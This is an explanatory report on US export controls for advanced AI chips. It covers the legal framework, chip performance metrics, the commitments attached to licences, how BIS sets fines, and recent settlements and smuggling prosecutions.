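# Losing access to AI chips: penalties for breaking export and security commitments

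## How governments control access to AI chips

AI chips are processors built to do the large amounts of arithmetic that machine learning requires. American companies design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted who may buy them, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to large-scale renting. Access usually comes with conditions. For example, a data centre in Malaysia may have to keep certain customers off its machines, and a reseller may have to find out who its customers really are. Any such promise or legal condition is a compute-access commitment, where "compute" means the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. When somebody breaks one, the government can respond with anything from a fine to restrictions on a whole country. Most of these responses block future shipments, and only a few affect chips that have already been delivered.

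### From designer to renter

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output improves. The H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, peaks at roughly 1,979 trillion operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that peak, one H100 would need about 400 years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the size at which the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a model posed systemic risk. Five thousand H100s would need about a month, provided that fast links join them, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Frontier models now take far more operations than that, but this is why governments worry about thousands of chips and not only about millions. Five thousand H100s fill about 625 servers, a fairly small amount of freight.

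Nvidia designs the H100 chip and decides whose orders to accept. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers, and a packaging step then joins the processor to its memory. A foundry can refuse a design, and American law gives it a reason to check its customers carefully. When a foundry or packaging company ships an advanced logic chip, the rules presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the company can show otherwise.

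Next, a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro mounts the chips, typically eight to a machine, and sells the machines directly or through distributors. This is the last stage at which a company can withhold the chips by not shipping them. Once the server is in a data centre, Nvidia and the server maker can refuse repairs, spare parts and software updates, which makes the machine harder to keep running over time but does not stop it immediately. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes Nvidia software that can indicate which country some of its newer chips are running in. Nvidia stresses that the software is not a "kill switch" and gives the company no way to disable a chip.

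The data centre's operator has a stronger hold over the chips because it controls the power and the network. It may own the servers or only rent floor space to the company that does. The seller of computing time is often a cloud provider, and sometimes a reseller that has bought a block of capacity and rents it out in pieces. The final renter never possesses a chip. Cloud providers already meter usage for billing and can in principle revoke access in real time, as Tang and Tran point out in a memo. This makes the cloud look like the easiest place to enforce a rule, but providers need to know whom to cut off, and the memo cites reports of actors linked to China who rented capacity through intermediaries that hid their identities.

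### What American export law covers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. BIS reviews licence applications for some goods and destinations case by case and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, which means the applicant should expect a refusal.

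The EAR apply only to items that are "subject to" them. BIS's *Part 734* defines these to include everything physically in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and many foreign-made goods that contain controlled American parts. The American content must usually exceed 25 per cent of the product's value, or 10 per cent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, though for some items any amount is enough. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The control list has one entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, and another for computers that contain them, 4A090.

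Three kinds of movement can trigger the need for a licence:

- An export sends an item out of the United States.
- A reexport sends it on from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer, in the definition of BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country.

In-country transfers matter for data centres because chips can change users without leaving the country. Suppose that a company in Malaysia lawfully imports a thousand chips for its own research and a year later hands them to another Malaysian firm. The chips may not even have moved, but they have a new user, and the law may require a new licence. Renting out time on the same chips was treated differently for many years. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law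 firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 remote-access rule narrows that position but does not abandon it.

Washington can regulate a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and sells to a customer in Singapore under a family of regulations called the foreign direct product rules. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, counts more than a dozen of them. The rule for advanced computing has two requirements. First, the item must be a chip or computer of a listed type. Second, it must be either the direct product of specified US technology or software, or the output of a plant in which some essential piece of equipment, which can be testing equipment, is itself a direct product of US technology or software. Since the most advanced foundries depend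 on American tools, the equipment criterion covers practically every leading AI chip in the world, even one that never enters the United States.

BIS has applied this logic broadly. In May 2025 it advised that certain chips sold in China had probably needed an American licence at some stage of their design or production, and that anyone who used them without authorisation risked penalties. Its power to enforce the rule abroad is more limited. BIS undertakes to follow the host country's laws as far as possible when it acts abroad, so it cannot enter a foreign data centre at will. Much of the rule's force probably comes from foreign companies' dependence on American supplies, which a foundry or server maker would put at risk by ignoring the rule.

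A worldwide rule could also disrupt ordinary manufacturing, because unfinished chips travel between countries. BIS therefore has a licence exception that lets private companies ship them for production and storage if neither the recipient nor the final customer is from a barred country.

Those barred countries are mainly the ones in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of states under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* draws the list from State Department notices. It includes China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. For export purposes China includes Hong Kong but not Macau, so the chip rules refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5". BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips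 to any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. This requirement covers the Singapore subsidiary of a company based in Shenzhen, for example.

### Measuring a chip's power

The rules need a number that says how powerful a chip is. They use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

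For the H100, TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are twice as long, so the TPP is the same and a designer gains nothing by quoting one format instead of the other. Data sheets often list a speed twice as high as the one used here because they assume that the chip can skip half of its calculations, which involve zeros. TPP does not count that shortcut.

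Because TPP can be added up across chips, regulators can also use it to set limits for a whole site or a whole year. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP, a threshold 758 H100s would exceed, to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. An earlier exception, now defunct, would have let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. AGORA, a database of AI laws, keeps a copy of the text as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

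TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. Whatever its TPP, a chip sits idle part of the time if it cannot fetch data from memory fast enough. BIS has recently added a separate limit on memory speed for some sales to China.

### The controls since 2022

The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips since 2022. On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them. Among other changes, it dropped a test based on the speed of the links between chips, which Nvidia had satisfied by selling versions with slower links in China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers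 with different allowances of computing power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it then. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on China by moving exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept one important part, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

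The January 2026 policy attaches a set of commitments to a sale. An exporter who wants case-by-case review must certify, among other things, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must establish who its own customers are, known as know-your-customer checks, and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The application must also list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

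How an export is reviewed also depends on its route. An H200 shipped to Shanghai from the United States gets a case-by-case review, while the same chip shipped directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. Tang and Tran explain the detour through the United States partly by the 25 per cent tariff it lets the government collect. They also doubt that anyone can verify promises about end use once the chips are in China, where American leverage is limited.

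Some foreign data centres can get AI chips without applying for a licence each time. BIS opened its validated end user scheme to them in the autumn of 2024, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would also have to give the US government assurances about the technology's security.

American government documents from late 2026 use "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". When BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a measure on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", it meant the same AI chips as before.

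### What a broken commitment can lead to

Export law mostly applies when an item moves, but the main exception, General Prohibition 10, can also cover a chip after delivery. It forbids anyone to use, sell, store, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Morgan Lewis observes that almost any of these acts would fit some stage in the life of a data-centre chip. The provision does not disable a smuggled H100, but it creates legal risk for a bank that lends against the chip and an engineer who repairs it, as well as for the smuggler.

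The table lists the main consequences. A denial order bars a named party from taking part in exports under the EAR. Nobody may supply controlled items to foreign parties on the Entity List without a licence.

| Consequence | Whom it hits | Does it reach chips already delivered? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The company or person that broke the rules | No; the chips keep running |
| Criminal prosecution | People and companies that US courts can reach | Only if the authorities seize the chips |
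| Denial order | The named party, and anyone who deals with it | Partly; others may not service them |
| Entity List | The named foreign party | Mostly no; it blocks new supply, including controlled parts and software |
| Loss of a licence or of validated end user status | The holder, and customers who relied on it | Mostly no; it stops later shipments |
| General Prohibition 10 | Anyone who knowingly uses, finances, services or resells a chip tied to a violation | Yes in law, but somebody has to find the chip |
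| Loss of cloud access | The renter | Yes, and at once; the chips stay with the provider |
| Disabling the hardware | Whoever holds the chip | Yes, but only if the chip has such a function |
| Tighter licensing for a whole country | Every buyer there, including those who kept the rules | Partly; passing chips to a new user or use may need a licence |

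## What counts as a breach

The consequences a company faces depend first on where its commitment came from. Suppose a data-centre operator has committed not to serve Chinese companies. It may be following a regulation, or it may have made the promise in a licence application, a contract with its chip supplier or a press release. Its government may also have promised the US government to keep such customers out.

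| Source of the commitment | Who can enforce it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation that binds everyone | BIS, and the Justice Department for crimes | Fine, denial order, prosecution |
| Condition of a licence | The same agencies | The same, and BIS can also withdraw the licence |
| Contract between seller and buyer | The other party, in court or arbitration | Stop supply or support, end the contract, claim damages |
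| Agreement between governments | The other government | Diplomatic pressure, tighter licensing |
| Voluntary pledge | Usually nobody | Public criticism, lost business |

Breaking a licence condition is a violation, just like breaking a regulation. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR that lists violations, forbids conduct contrary to the regulations or to any licence or order issued under them.

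A contract binds fewer people. If a reseller breaks a promise to a server maker, the server maker can sue the reseller, but usually not the reseller's customers, who signed nothing with it. BIS cannot sue on the contract. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests a partial remedy, in which each customer attests that it will follow the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its own customers.

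Agreements between governments do not normally bind the companies in either country. A data centre can therefore follow every rule that applies to it and still lose its supply of chips because its government broke a promise.

A voluntary pledge can become enforceable if a company repeats it to BIS, because false statements to the agency are violations. The EAR also treat statements to BIS as "continuing in effect", so if the facts change, the company must tell BIS in writing as soon as it has information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to the change.

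### What the company knew

The most basic violation in the EAR requires no intent. A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence has broken the rules even if an employee misread the control list. BIS can then open a civil case with a charging letter, which sets out the alleged facts and the provisions the company broke.

A breach is criminal only if it is wilful, which American courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The same exports can lead to both criminal and administrative cases. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 in which a supplier of chip-design software pleaded guilty and also settled with BIS over exports to China.

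Ignorance can be a complete defence, even in a civil case. Many of the rules on AI chips require a licence only if the company has "knowledge" of some fact, so a company without that knowledge does not need one. Morrison Foerster explain that the remote-access requirement in the November 2026 rule applies only if the exporter knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies barred companies above the rule's threshold. The same rule's new licence requirement for Malaysia depends on the destination, so an exporter who sends H100s there without a licence or an exemption is in breach, whatever it believed about the customer.

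Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts, which lawyers call wilful blindness. The definition gives no figure for "high". It also seems to exclude simple carelessness, since a company must have had some facts to disregard or some reason to avoid learning more. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to act against companies that should have realised what was happening. The "high probability" wording was still in use when Carlson wrote in 2025.

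BIS has changed how heavily it relies on that wording. Carlson regards the July 2025 settlement as an escalation because BIS relied on what the exporter had reason to know, not only on what it knew. A $5.8 million settlement in August 2025 is further evidence of this change.

### Red flags

Arguments about knowledge often depend on red flags, the warning signs that should make a seller suspicious. BIS keeps a general list, which had 29 entries before November 2026. The entries include odd customers, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and odd deliveries, such as a shipment whose final destination is a freight forwarder.

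If a seller sees no red flags, it can normally rely on what the customer says. If it sees one, it must ask about the final user, use and destination. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag; otherwise it should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS, usually by applying for a licence. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge". Managers cannot protect the company by telling sales staff to avoid the subject, because BIS regards that as self-blinding and can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm.

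The industry guidance of May 2025 added 11 red flags for advanced chips. They include a buyer with a residential address whose order is too large for personal use, a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. BIS also advised closer scrutiny of data centres able to run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers, enough for very roughly 6,000 to 8,000 H100s.

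These signs vary in strength. One of the 11 is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. That is true of a smuggler's shell company, but also of many honest AI start-ups. Ordering servers for a data centre that lacks the power to run them is much harder to explain innocently.

BIS can also put a company on notice by writing to it about suspect parties, and the company should then look for red flags in its dealings with them. Published guidance can have a similar effect on a whole industry. In May 2025, for example, BIS issued a warning about Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend processors. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring the agency's own knowledge on industry. A company that deals in the chips after such a warning can hardly claim it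 was unaware of the risk.

### Training AI for barred parties

On the same day, 13 May 2025, the agency addressed companies that train AI models for customers in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training
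- transferring chips that a provider already holds, if the new user will train models for those customers
- any support or contract work by a "US person" that may assist the training.

The licence requirement applies only if the company knows both that the training is for a barred party and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The second fact is much harder to establish. A chip supplier may know that its customer trains models for a firm in Beijing without knowing what the firm will do with them. The November 2026 rule added a simpler test for large volumes of compute, based on where the customer is headquartered and how much is supplied. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

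Under the policy statement, BIS may also put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that "could support" those military uses, even if the parties have violated nothing. *Rescind and Replace* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that this could punish parties who lacked the required knowledge. A foreign cloud provider could therefore comply with the law and still lose access to chips.

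### Five hard cases

An American server maker sells a hundred servers to a German distributor. The distributor sells them to a Polish trading company, which ships them to Shenzhen without a licence. The trading company is clearly in breach, and its state of mind affects only whether the case is also criminal. The two earlier sellers are in breach if they had knowledge of what was about to happen. BIS can also charge anyone who caused or aided a violation. That provision does not mention knowledge, though aiding someone usually implies it.

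It is less certain what the server maker should have asked. It knew that a distributor would not be the final user, and BIS treats uncertainty about the final user as a red flag, particularly for advanced computing items. The server maker has a fairly good defence if it obtained the name of a real data centre and checked it, but a poor one if it asked nothing, even though two other companies stood between it and Shenzhen.

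A takeover raises a different problem, because the customer was acceptable when it bought the chips. Suppose a Japanese company lawfully buys 1,000 H100s for its own research, and a Shenzhen group acquires the company two years later. The original sale remains lawful, provided the seller did not know the takeover was coming. New shipments need a licence because the company now has a Chinese parent.

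The chips already in Japan are harder to classify. They have not moved and the same company uses them, so the takeover alone may not count as an in-country transfer. But 1,000 H100s add up to about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold in the remote-access rule, and that rule covers changes of use after delivery. If the Japanese company gives its parent's engineers access to all the machines, it probably needs a licence. It is less clear whether the company's own research now counts as compute supplied to a Chinese-owned company. A much simpler breach is also possible. If the company told BIS in an export document that it had no Chinese parent, it must correct that statement, and failing to do so is a violation.

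In the third case, attackers break into a Norwegian data centre and run their own training jobs for a week, although the operator had reasonable security. The attackers have committed crimes under ordinary hacking laws. The operator has probably not broken the EAR's general rules, since it did not choose to give the attackers access and did not know they had it.

A licence could change that answer, depending on its wording. An operator that took the security measures its licence required kept its commitment. But if the licence required it to prevent all unauthorised access, the intrusion itself may be a violation, because the basic civil offence does not require fault. The operator would be in a far worse position if it discovered the intruders and let the jobs continue, or if it had certified to BIS that the site was secure and then concealed the attack.

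An operator that misses a reporting deadline has committed a breach even if all its chips are still in place, because the EAR treat failure to file a required report as a violation in itself. In this case, the operator alone has committed the violation. It is unclear how serious the violation is. BIS has a category of "minor or technical" violations, which includes immaterial filing errors and accidental record-keeping failures. Companies can disclose several of these together in a short quarterly report. A late filing about AI chips might fall into this category if there are no aggravating factors, but it is not among BIS's examples.

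BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, exempts shipments to American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries from the new licence requirement, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". An exporter that never files the report could lose the exemption, which would make its shipment an unlicensed export. It is less clear what happens if the report is a few days late.

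Finally, a company registered in Ireland but owned by a group in Beijing rents 1,000 H100s and tells the cloud provider that its owners are two Irish citizens. Before the remote-access rule, this would mostly have been a matter of contract and fraud law. Now the company risks being charged with evasion and with causing the provider to supply compute without a licence. It may also have violated the EAR's ban on false statements, which covers those that reach BIS through someone else. That charge is less certain if the provider never passed the lie on to BIS.

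A provider is probably not in breach if it made proper checks and the renter lied convincingly about its ownership. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, but enforcement cases will probably have to show how many layers of holding companies a provider must trace. Meanwhile, a provider whose contract requires truthful information about ownership can cut the renter off as soon as it learns of the lie.

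### Diversion, poor security and bad paperwork

The EAR's list of violations does not rank them. A company that diverts a thousand chips and one that files a report late can both face a civil fine or a denial order. BIS distinguishes between such cases when it decides what penalty to seek. In civil settlements, its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* governs that decision. Under the guidance, voluntary disclosure counts in a company's favour, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation counts against it.

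Diversion deserves the heaviest penalties because it gives chips to the people the controls are meant to exclude, and governments can rarely get them back. It is also usually deliberate and profitable. If a smuggler makes $10 million on each shipment and keeps it even when caught, and the authorities catch one shipment in five, the fine has to exceed $50 million before the business loses money on average. Few shell companies could pay that, so fines alone are unlikely to be enough.

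Poor security is different because the operator did not want the intrusion and may have lost money from it. Fining operators heavily for every successful attack would give them a reason to hide attacks that the government needs to hear about quickly. It makes more sense to penalize operators for failing to take the security measures they promised. BIS could hold back further chips until they take them. Lying about security is worse and should be treated more severely.

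A late report does little harm by itself, and a small, predictable penalty is probably enough for an honest mistake. But BIS cannot monitor every rack in Malaysia itself, so it depends on companies to report where the chips are and who uses them. Repeated failures to report should lead to an inspection as well as a larger fine, because an operator that has sold its chips has a reason to stop filing reports.

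## Fines and criminal prosecution

The Export Control Reform Act gives the US government two main ways to punish a breach. BIS can fine a company in a civil case, and the Justice Department can prosecute anyone who acted wilfully. Established companies usually settle and pay a fine, while prosecutors pursue the people behind smugglers' shell companies.

### The legal maximums

The act's penalty section, *Penalties* in the U.S. Code, allows a civil fine of $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rises with inflation and is now $374,474, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. That figure dates from January 2025. It did not rise for 2026 because a government shutdown kept officials from publishing the price index needed for the calculation,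 as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

The fixed sum exceeds twice the transaction's value only when the transaction is worth less than about $187,000. AI servers usually cost more than that, but the fixed sum can greatly raise the maximum penalty for cheaper goods. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports that in April 2026 BIS announced a $1.7 million penalty against a Californian manufacturer that had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. Twice the value of the sales would have been about $800,000, but the legal limit was about $6.7 million because each of the 18 violations had its own maximum.

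A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Some of the smuggling schemes below involved far more money than that, but a general federal sentencing law also allows a fine of twice the gain. The convicted person must forfeit the gross proceeds, any property used in the crime and the exported goods. Prosecutors often add other charges. WCBM's *Four Charged in US–China Scheme to Illegally Export Advanced NVIDIA AI Chips* reported a Florida case in which smuggling carried up to 10 years per count and money laundering up to 20. Actual sentences are usually much shorter than these maximums.

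### How BIS sets a fine

Instead of fining a company, BIS can close the case, send a warning letter, or require training under a denial order that takes effect only if the company misbehaves again. If it does seek a fine, it normally tries to settle. Its current method for settlements dates from September 2024, when it revised its guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

The calculation starts from a base amount, which depends on whether the company reported itself and whether BIS considers the case "egregious", meaning particularly serious. Suppose an American distributor sells $30 million of AI servers to a Malaysian company, which sends them on to Shenzhen without a licence. If BIS treats the sale as one violation, the legal maximum is $60 million, and the base amounts are as follows.

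| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor reported it | Up to half the transaction value: $15 million | Up to half the legal maximum: $30 million |
| BIS learned of it another way | Up to the transaction value: $30 million | Up to the legal maximum: $60 million |

If the distributor's managers knew where the servers were going and hid it, BIS would probably consider the case egregious. BIS gives most weight to wilfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, and harm to the purposes of the controls, such as national security. If a salesperson merely missed a warning sign and the company reported the sale after an internal audit, the base amount would more likely be $15 million or less.

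BIS then adjusts the base amount, counting a good compliance programme, prompt corrective action and unusual cooperation in the company's favour and past violations against it. The company also benefits if BIS would probably have granted a licence. That argument has become slightly more plausible for H200s sold to an ordinary Chinese business, since BIS now reviews such exports case by case, but it would hardly help a company that sold more powerful chips or supplied a military buyer.

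The distributor would take a risk by refusing to settle. In a settlement, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction, but in litigation it can charge every violation. A single unlicensed export might also involve two false statements in the export filing. If each of the three charges counted the full value of the sale, the maximum penalty would be $180 million.

If the distributor had instead leased the servers to a barred customer for $3 million, the transaction value would generally be the value of the lease. The maximum would then fall to $6 million, even though the hardware was the same.

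BIS can also suspend payment of a fine for a probationary period, as it did with the brush manufacturer. If the company breaks the terms, the full amount can become due. BIS considers whether the company can afford to pay. A settlement may also require audits by an outside expert. For a small distributor, a suspended fine and two years of audits may be more useful than a fine that would bankrupt it.

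The discount for self-reporting is large, but it does not always make reporting the cheaper choice. At the top of each range, and ignoring the risk of prosecution, a distributor that reports an ordinary violation pays $15 million, while one that stays silent pays $30 million if BIS catches it. Silence therefore costs less on average when the chance of getting caught is below one half. If BIS raised the fine to $60 million because the distributor had deliberately kept quiet, silence would cost less only when the chance was below one quarter.

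### Companies that settled

Cadence Design Systems, a chip-design software supplier, pleaded guilty in July 2025 after supplying controlled technology to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that the outcome included a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures, but does not name the company. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* links the $95 million penalty to Cadence.

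In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. They had sent ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC after the US put SMIC on the Entity List. The equipment went to South Korea for assembly and testing and then to China. Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, describes 54 unlicensed reexports between March 2021 and June 2022.

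BIS described the fine as the legal maximum of twice the transaction value. Edwards puts the value of the equipment reexported from South Korea at $118.45 million, and twice that is $236.9 million, which is less than the fine. The settlement may therefore include other transactions, or some shipments so small that the fixed maximum was higher than twice their value. The settlement was civil and involved no criminal conviction. Applied Materials also agreed to two annual audits and further training.

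Exyte, a German engineering company, reported its own violations and paid $1.5 million in January 2026. Its Shanghai subsidiary had helped transfer about $2.85 million of equipment within China to an SMIC plant. The penalty was about half the value of the goods, compared with roughly twice the value for Applied Materials. The two results are close to opposite corners of the table above, though self-reporting is probably not the only reason for the difference.

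Still, the law firm Troutman warns that companies may prefer to handle violations internally if BIS becomes more aggressive about fining those that come forward. This worry is reasonable, because a company can estimate the cost of reporting fairly well but has only a vague idea of its chance of getting caught.

Cooperation can also help a company avoid prosecution. The German company Bosch sent sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without the required licence between September 2020 and September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Bosch cooperated, paid BIS $36 million in June 2026 and became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, as Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reported.

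Record-keeping failures can also lead to fines. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, paid $1 million in February 2026 over several failures. According to Edwards, one affiliate had not kept the records of product demonstrations in China that its licence required. The case also involved unlicensed exports, so it does not show how much BIS would fine a company for missing records alone.

These five settlements show how BIS treats established companies that deal with restricted Chinese buyers, but none of them concerned AI chips. The main AI chip cases so far have been criminal prosecutions of individuals and small firms.

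### People accused of smuggling

A criminal charge is only an accusation. It may be a complaint, which an investigator swears before a judge, or an indictment, which a grand jury approves. A conviction requires a guilty plea or a guilty verdict. Most publicly announced AI chip cases began with charges that the defendants can still contest.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Its members allegedly used straw buyers, replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and described the chips as "adapters". Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October, and investigators traced more than $50 million in funding to China, according to FEDagent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling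 Ring*. As of the January 2026 update to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu was on bond awaiting sentencing, and Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan were in custody facing charges.

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. All three had links to Super Micro, which Liaw co-founded, but the indictment did not name the company, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The defendants allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which forwarded $510 million of them to China, according to Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026).

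On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao. They allege that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under criminal investigation, and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Hart's *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (2026) mentions that a Super Micro contractor had been convicted by October, but this remains unconfirmed.

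Two other cases involve servers. Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, was arrested on 1 October 2026 on three counts. Prosecutors accuse him of falsifying documents and routing servers worth over $300 million to China through other countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In the other case, three defendants, Zheng, Kelly and English, allegedly posed as buyers from Thailand. The Department of Justice alleges that English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, and that 600 of them contained a chip that required a licence.

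The remaining two cases involve smaller sums. Four people allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Florida company, to buy chips for China. They exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s, according to Dennis. Two people behind ALX Solutions in California allegedly sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster note that the company was formed 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips.

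### Seventeen defendants and an eighteen-fold rise

On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) defended their record in a joint statement, counting seventeen defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. They did not list the cases, but the six above have seventeen defendants if we include Hao Global and exclude Shao, whom prosecutors added later.

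| Case | Defendants by 16 November 2026 | What prosecutors announced |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | 2 | Charges |
| Janford Realtor | 4 | Charges |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 4, including Hao Global | Two guilty pleas, two people charged |
| Super Micro servers | 3 | Charges |
| Servers ordered in Thai companies' names | 3 | Charges |
| Greg Lui | 1 | Charges |

The count is therefore plausible, but it covers charges, not convictions. The departments also referred to "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Reaching that total seems to require counting all $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, since prosecutors say only about a fifth of them went on to China.

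The departments said that fines had reached new highs, "representing an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". This claim is much harder to accept because they gave no totals, dates or method.

Total fines cannot have risen that much, based on public figures. Under Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate a record $300 million in 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect Dramatic Increase in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). Eighteen times that one fine is $5.4 billion. The penalties against Cadence, Applied Materials, Bosch, Exyte, Teledyne FLIR and the brush manufacturer, together with the $5.8 million settlement of August 2025, come to about $393 million. There may be other penalties, but they would have to total at least $5 billion to close the gap.

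The fines still don't support the claim after adjusting for time. Seagate's fine alone averages $75 million a year over Biden's four-year term, while the seven later penalties average about $215 million a year over the 22 months to November 2026. The later rate is nearly three times as high, and the ratio could be lower because the Biden figure leaves out every other fine. The departments may have compared typical fines, excluded Seagate or picked a quiet year as the baseline. Unless their method is known, their figure is poor evidence of how much enforcement has changed.

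Fines do seem to be rising, though. The think tank CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reached that conclusion in September 2026, but also found that government-led training and outreach had slowed. Bigger fines do little for a company that misunderstands the rules. Applied Materials' trade staff had reportedly concluded that "substantial transformation" in South Korea made the equipment foreign. BIS replied that the EAR do not use that test, which comes from customs law. Better outreach might have corrected the mistake before 54 shipments left for China.

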